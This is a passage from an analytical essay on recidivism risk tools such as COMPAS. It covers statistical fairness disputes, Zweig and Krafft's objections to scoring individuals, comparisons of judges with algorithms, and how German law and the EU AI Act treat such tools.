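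There are 2,454 white defendants in the data, so about 294 of the 1,488 recorded as non-reoffenders would really have reoffended. If COMPAS had given them medium or high scores 52 percent of the time, as it did the known white reoffenders, about 153 people would move from the false positives to the true positives. The white false positive rate would fall from 23 to 16 percent, while the Black rate would stay at 45 percent. The scores would also no longer mean the same thing for both groups, because about 77 percent of white defendants with a medium or high score would have reoffended, compared with 63 percent of Black defendants.

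The gap in false positives would shrink only if COMPAS had flagged fewer than 23 percent of the hidden reoffenders, a lower share than among the recorded non-reoffenders. That seems unlikely. A tool can be fair in both ways when base rates are equal, but COMPAS would not have been. Nobody knows whether the true rates are equal, so this tests how much the conclusions depend on arrest records and does not estimate the bias.

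Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) go further in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, arguing that making a tool fairer need not make it worse at predicting actual crime, because the arrests used to measure its accuracy are biased. They know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. Their argument is a serious challenge to treating Broward's base rates as facts about behaviour, but it doesn't show that the true rates are equal, since, as they say, reliable data exist only on who gets arrested. They also conclude from a causal analysis that race itself raises COMPAS scores, and that models of this kind amplify the bias in the data.

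### Secrecy before fairness

Rudin and colleagues dispute ProPublica's finding that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score, even after allowing for age, gender, criminal history and later reoffending. They argue that this calculation assumed the wrong relationship between age and score. According to Northpointe's documentation, the raw score changes with age in a straight line. If so, the lowest scores found at each age should also lie on a straight line, but in the Broward data they form a curve. After subtracting this curve, Rudin and colleagues found that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history. They can't confirm this, because the formula is secret and they lacked many of the questionnaire answers.

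Rudin and colleagues see the secrecy of COMPAS as the real scandal. Researchers have argued for years about whether the formula is racist without being able to read it, and defendants cannot check their scores for mistakes. Rudin and colleagues found many people with long criminal records and low scores, and could not tell whether typing errors, faulty data or the formula itself was responsible. They would put transparency before any statistical measure of fairness, especially since simple published models based on age and past crimes predict just as well.

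Two employees of equivant replied that the general risk model uses at most 40 variables, not 137, and that the agencies using COMPAS have full access to its structure. Räz accepts part of the first point but not the second, because access for paying customers helps neither independent researchers nor the person being scored.

Publishing the formula would let people check individual scores and might settle whether race affects them, but it would not settle the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe. The model based on age alone is as transparent as a model can be, and its false positives still fall more heavily on Black defendants.

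## Why do Zweig and Krafft doubt that such tools should help judge individuals, and does the argument hold?

Even a published formula whose scores meant the same for every group would judge a defendant by what other people had done, and Zweig and Krafft see this as a problem in itself. Across their articles, Zweig's 2019 book and her talks, they make five objections: a prediction comes from other people's behaviour, the person often can't disprove it, its rules allow no exceptions, nobody is clearly accountable for it, and the measures of a good prediction conflict. The main difficulty for their argument is that most of this also applies to human judges.

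### Judged by other people's behaviour

According to Zweig and Krafft, the system finds the group of people with known behaviour who are most like the new person. It then treats the share of that group who reoffended as the new person's own probability of reoffending.

Zweig compares this to car insurance, where new drivers pay according to the accidents of earlier drivers in the same class. She finds insurance fair in one respect, because everyone who gets a licence at 18 starts in the same place and after that only their own driving counts. She objects that COMPAS also takes into account whether a person's parents and siblings have committed crimes and whether the parents divorced early. Such things may shape people, but people aren't responsible for them and can't change them.

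Insurance also spreads the cost of accidents over everyone in the class, but courts can't spread a prison sentence this way. If 75 of 100 people in a class would reoffend and a judge jails them all, each of the other 25 serves a full sentence that prevents no crime.

In slides for a graduation ceremony, Zweig's Algorithm Accountability Lab (2018) argues that a 75 percent risk means that 75 of 100 people "exactly like" this person reoffended, and that it does not describe the person. The lab calls this "algorithmische Sippenhaftung" (algorithmic kin liability), after the practice of punishing a whole family for one member's offence.

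But people are "exactly like" each other only in the facts the designers chose to record. A 19-year-old with no previous arrests belongs to a high-risk group by age and a low-risk group by criminal history. Zweig, Krafft and Georg Wenzelburger also point out that there may be quite different kinds of offenders, such as people with and without a drug addiction. A simple formula gives each fact the same weight for both kinds unless its designers build in the distinction by hand.

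A parent's criminal record is a weaker example than it seems. The COMPAS questionnaire covers it, but Northpointe's list of inputs to the violence score includes no family history, so a parent's prison term may have no effect on the risk scores. Age is a better example because it does affect the scores and defendants cannot change it.

This first part of the argument isn't enough to rule out risk scores, since any forecast from experience relies on other cases. Doctors, for example, base a prognosis on what happened to earlier patients. Zweig and Krafft accept this, and write that knowledge from experience always involves some prejudice in the literal sense of judging in advance. Their objection is strongest where a score affects punishment, because punishment is supposed to depend on what the person did, and much weaker where a score determines who gets a scarce therapy place.

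### Predictions that prisoners cannot disprove

Zweig and Krafft use the example of a bank loan to explain one-sided feedback. If a bank lends money to someone who doesn't repay it, the bank learns that its prediction was wrong. But a rejected applicant has no way to show that they would have repaid. Similarly, a defendant whom a judge keeps in jail on a system's advice can't show that they wouldn't have committed a crime if released.

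This also makes the system harder to correct. Social media companies can keep adjusting their software because users' clicks constantly show what they want to see. A risk tool that learned from new cases would get feedback only on the people whom courts had released. Zweig and Krafft write that nobody yet knows how such one-sided feedback affects a learning system.

The problem is real, but it affects human judgment just as much. Johnnie Baxstrom and the others held with him in New York could prove the experts wrong only because a legal ruling ended their detention.

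Researchers can partly get around the problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Jon Kleinberg and a different group of co-authors did this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), a study of bail in New York City. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would jail, and the records of those people show what similar people who were jailed might have done. The method works only for groups, and only for the kinds of people whom some judges release. It still gives an individual prisoner no way to disprove a prediction.

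### Rules that do not bend

Zweig and Krafft write that, in the best case, a human prejudice is flexible and gives a first indication before a structured decision process begins. They call the rules of a finished system "algorithmically legitimised prejudices" because the software applies them without exception.

This is true only of the score. Judges can set a COMPAS score aside, so its effect on the sentence depends on how they use that freedom.

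Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied this for Virginia's sentencing tool in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. They found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But they found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to rely on the scores less over time. One reason reoffending did not clearly fall was that judges were lenient with young defendants, even though the tool rated them as high-risk.

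Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence because they consider young people less to blame, but the tool counted youth as a sign of danger. Judges therefore bent the rule for a reason that a forecast of reoffending doesn't include. This supports Zweig and Krafft's view that a fixed rule can miss what matters in a case, but it weakens their fear that the rule will dictate the outcome.

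Inflexibility also has an advantage. Slides for a March 2018 talk by the Algorithm Accountability Lab (2018) present the hope that software would be objective, meaning that the same data always lead to the same decision. That would benefit defendants whose freedom depends on which judge they get, but a consistent rule also repeats its mistakes in every similar case.

### Who is responsible?

Zweig calls the path from the first research to the final decision the "long chain of responsibility". Researchers invent a method and programmers turn it into software. Data scientists then choose a method, select the data and train the system. An institution puts the system to use, and its staff enter the data and interpret the results. Zweig argues in her book that this spreads responsibility over so many people that it's hard to assign to any one of them. In her handout for the Bundestag, the Algorithm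 Accountability Lab says that keeping track is difficult but not impossible.

With COMPAS, for example, Northpointe chose the questions and set the boundaries between the risk classes. Criminal justice staff fill in the answers, and agencies decide what to use the scores for, even if Brennan never planned for that use.

The judge may also be under pressure. In its slides, the Algorithm Accountability Lab (July 2019) warns that decision-makers have limited attention, that "best practice" may require them to use the software, and that they may delegate their responsibility to it.

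Judges who sentence without software also rely on a chain of police officers, probation staff and expert witnesses. But a defendant's lawyer can question a witness in court, whereas Loomis could not examine the formula behind his scores. Legislators could fix much of this by requiring disclosure and specifying who is responsible for each step. The chain is therefore a good argument for strict conditions on risk scores, but not for giving them up.

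### Does disagreement about fairness rule out algorithms?

Zweig and Krafft say that some situations are fundamentally unsuited to an algorithm, which oversimplifies them. They see a conflict between fairness goals, such as equal false positive rates and scores that mean the same thing for each group, as "a further indication" that a situation is of this kind.

This is the weakest part of the argument. Zweig and Krafft acknowledge that human experts face the same conflict, so if it disqualified software, it would disqualify judges too. Their proposal to use several systems side by side also makes little sense if none of them suits the situation.

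A narrower version of the argument holds up. A single system scores everyone using the same answer to a disputed moral question, which is a reason to choose that answer openly. Software can make this easier because its designers have to state exactly what they want it to achieve.

### The risk matrix

Zweig's general method for deciding when to allow such systems is a chart with two axes. One is the total damage that wrong decisions could do to all the individuals concerned, plus any further harm to society. The other is how easily people can turn to another system or get a second opinion. The more damage a system can do and the harder it is to avoid, the more control it needs.

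Zweig and Krafft (2019) give the fullest account in a report published by the Federation of German Consumer Organisations. They divide the chart into five classes, each of which adds to the requirements of the one before:

| Class | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None in advance; outsiders investigate if they suspect harm | Personalised clothing adverts |
| 1 | Operators disclose the quality measure, the learning method and how people use the results, and allow black-box tests | A search engine that personalises little |
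| 2 | Operators also describe the data and let others recalculate the system's quality | Personalised job adverts |
| 3 | Experts can check everything, including the training data and the learning process | Targeted election adverts |
| 4 | No use of learning systems, unless a large enough overall benefit can be proven | China's planned citizen score |

A second opinion can come from a person instead of another machine. Some German states check tax returns automatically, and taxpayers can't choose a different system. But they can object and have an official look at the case, which reduces the risk.

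In *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*, first published in 2020, Krafft, Zweig and König don't assign the prediction of reoffending to any class in the matrix. They mention it under class 3, but only as an example of a question that an audit can't answer, namely how much worse it is to detain a harmless person than to release a dangerous one. Class 4 is for systems that affect fundamental values and involve unacceptable trade-offs. Whether risk scores belong there depends on whether a society is willing to accept wrongful imprisonment at the rate these scores produce.

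The matrix's axes still point to class 3 at least, because losing one's freedom is a severe harm and defendants can't choose a different court or risk tool, although they can appeal. COMPAS would fail that standard because independent experts can't check how Northpointe built it. By the matrix's logic, courts shouldn't use COMPAS in its present form, even if they may use another risk tool.

### How far do Zweig and Krafft go?

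Zweig and Krafft don't call for a ban on risk scores in court. In their chapter on fairness, they say there seem to be situations in which nobody should use such systems. They cite the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, who opposes using them in the justice system, but don't adopt his position.

Zweig and Krafft were more cautious when they wrote with Wenzelburger, also in 2018. The three recommended independent oversight bodies, protected from political and commercial pressure as constitutional courts are. These bodies would have access to the training data and to judges' final decisions, so they could look for discrimination. People rated high-risk should be able to comment on their data and the method, and to appeal. Every step should be explained in terms non-specialists can understand. The most drastic sanction would be to stop using a system. But the three also thought it would be naive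 not to take advantage of what algorithms do well, especially combining large amounts of data.

Zweig and Krafft worried that only the simplest systems could be explained in this way and that these would probably predict too poorly. But Rudin and colleagues found that simple published models predict reoffending as well as COMPAS does, so courts wouldn't have to give up accuracy to get an explanation.

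### Would judges do better alone?

Courts that stop using risk scores still have to make predictions. A judge who refuses bail also compares the defendant with people the judge has seen before, usually without tracking how often such comparisons prove right.

Zweig and Krafft themselves stress the weaknesses of human judgment, but the study of parole hearings they cite is doubtful evidence. In 2011, Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso reported on more than 1,000 parole decisions in Israel. The share of favorable decisions fell from about 65 percent at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, and jumped back up after a meal break. The finding became known as the "hungry judges" effect.

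Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same year that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last before a break, and they succeeded much less often than those with one. In 2016, Andreas Glöckner added that favourable decisions take longer. Judges who avoid starting a long case just before a break would produce part of the same pattern even if they weren't hungry. The study is therefore poor evidence that judges are irrational, and it doesn't prove that software would do better.

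Direct comparisons between people and algorithms are more useful. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave 400 people recruited online short descriptions of defendants from Broward County. Each person judged whether 50 of the 1,000 defendants would reoffend, using seven facts that included age, sex, the charge and previous offences. The majority verdict of 20 people was right 67 percent of the time, and COMPAS was right 65 percent of the time. A formula that used only age and number of previous convictions was also right 67 percent of the time.

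Zweig's book cites the finding that lay people predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS. But the participants in that study learned after each answer whether it was right, an advantage judges rarely have.

Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and Jennifer Skeem tested how much this mattered in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020). They got nearly the same result when they copied the original conditions, but in three other data sets, algorithms beat people. The gap was especially large when participants didn't learn the right answers. Algorithms also did better than people when both had more information about each defendant. In some tests, algorithms were right almost 90 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for people.

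The largest gaps call for some caution. Where few people reoffend, predicting that nobody will is also right about 90 percent of the time, so a high share of correct answers doesn't prove that a tool can identify dangerous people. Neither study tested judges with a defendant in front of them. Science Media Center's *Genauigkeit von Algorithmen bei Vorhersage für Risiko von Rückfallkriminalität* quotes an expert who points out that both experiments took place in a very narrow setting.

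The New York bail study did look at real judges' decisions. Endrass (2023) reports, in slides on forensic risk assessment, that judges had released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the study's algorithm ranked in the riskiest percentile. More than half of those released then missed a court date. In a simulation, following the algorithm could have cut the number of people in jail by up to 42 percent with no increase in missed court dates.

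This is the best evidence against Zweig and Krafft's doubts, because a better forecast could have spared thousands of people jail. But the study used a model its researchers had built, not COMPAS, and the result came from a simulation. In Virginia, where real judges received real scores, the expected benefit largely failed to appear. It is fair to conclude that a good algorithm can predict better than judges, but not that courts make better decisions when they have one.

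### German and European law

German law already requires much of what Zweig and Krafft want. Under section 57 of the Criminal Code, a court that considers releasing a prisoner early must look at factors including the person's personality, past life, offence, conduct in prison and living conditions. The Federal Court of Justice has held that statistical instruments can indicate a basic level of risk but can't replace a thorough examination of the individual. A German judge could therefore consider a score but not rely on it alone, which is close to what the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in Loomis's case.

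Some legal scholars see a greater danger when police use such forecasts before any crime has happened. *Self-imposed Algorithmic Thoughtlessness and the Automation of Crime Control* (2022) concludes that software for predicting which people will commit crimes erodes constitutional guarantees.

The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has prohibited AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity.

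The Act allows tools that help law enforcement authorities assess the risk of reoffending based on more than a profile alone. Annex III classes these tools as high-risk, which brings duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight. The duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

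The EU AI Act's prohibited and high-risk categories resemble classes 4 and 3 of Zweig's matrix. If a court used a tool like COMPAS alongside the facts of a proven offence, the tool would probably count as high-risk rather than prohibited. This assumes that its fixed formula counts as AI under the Act.
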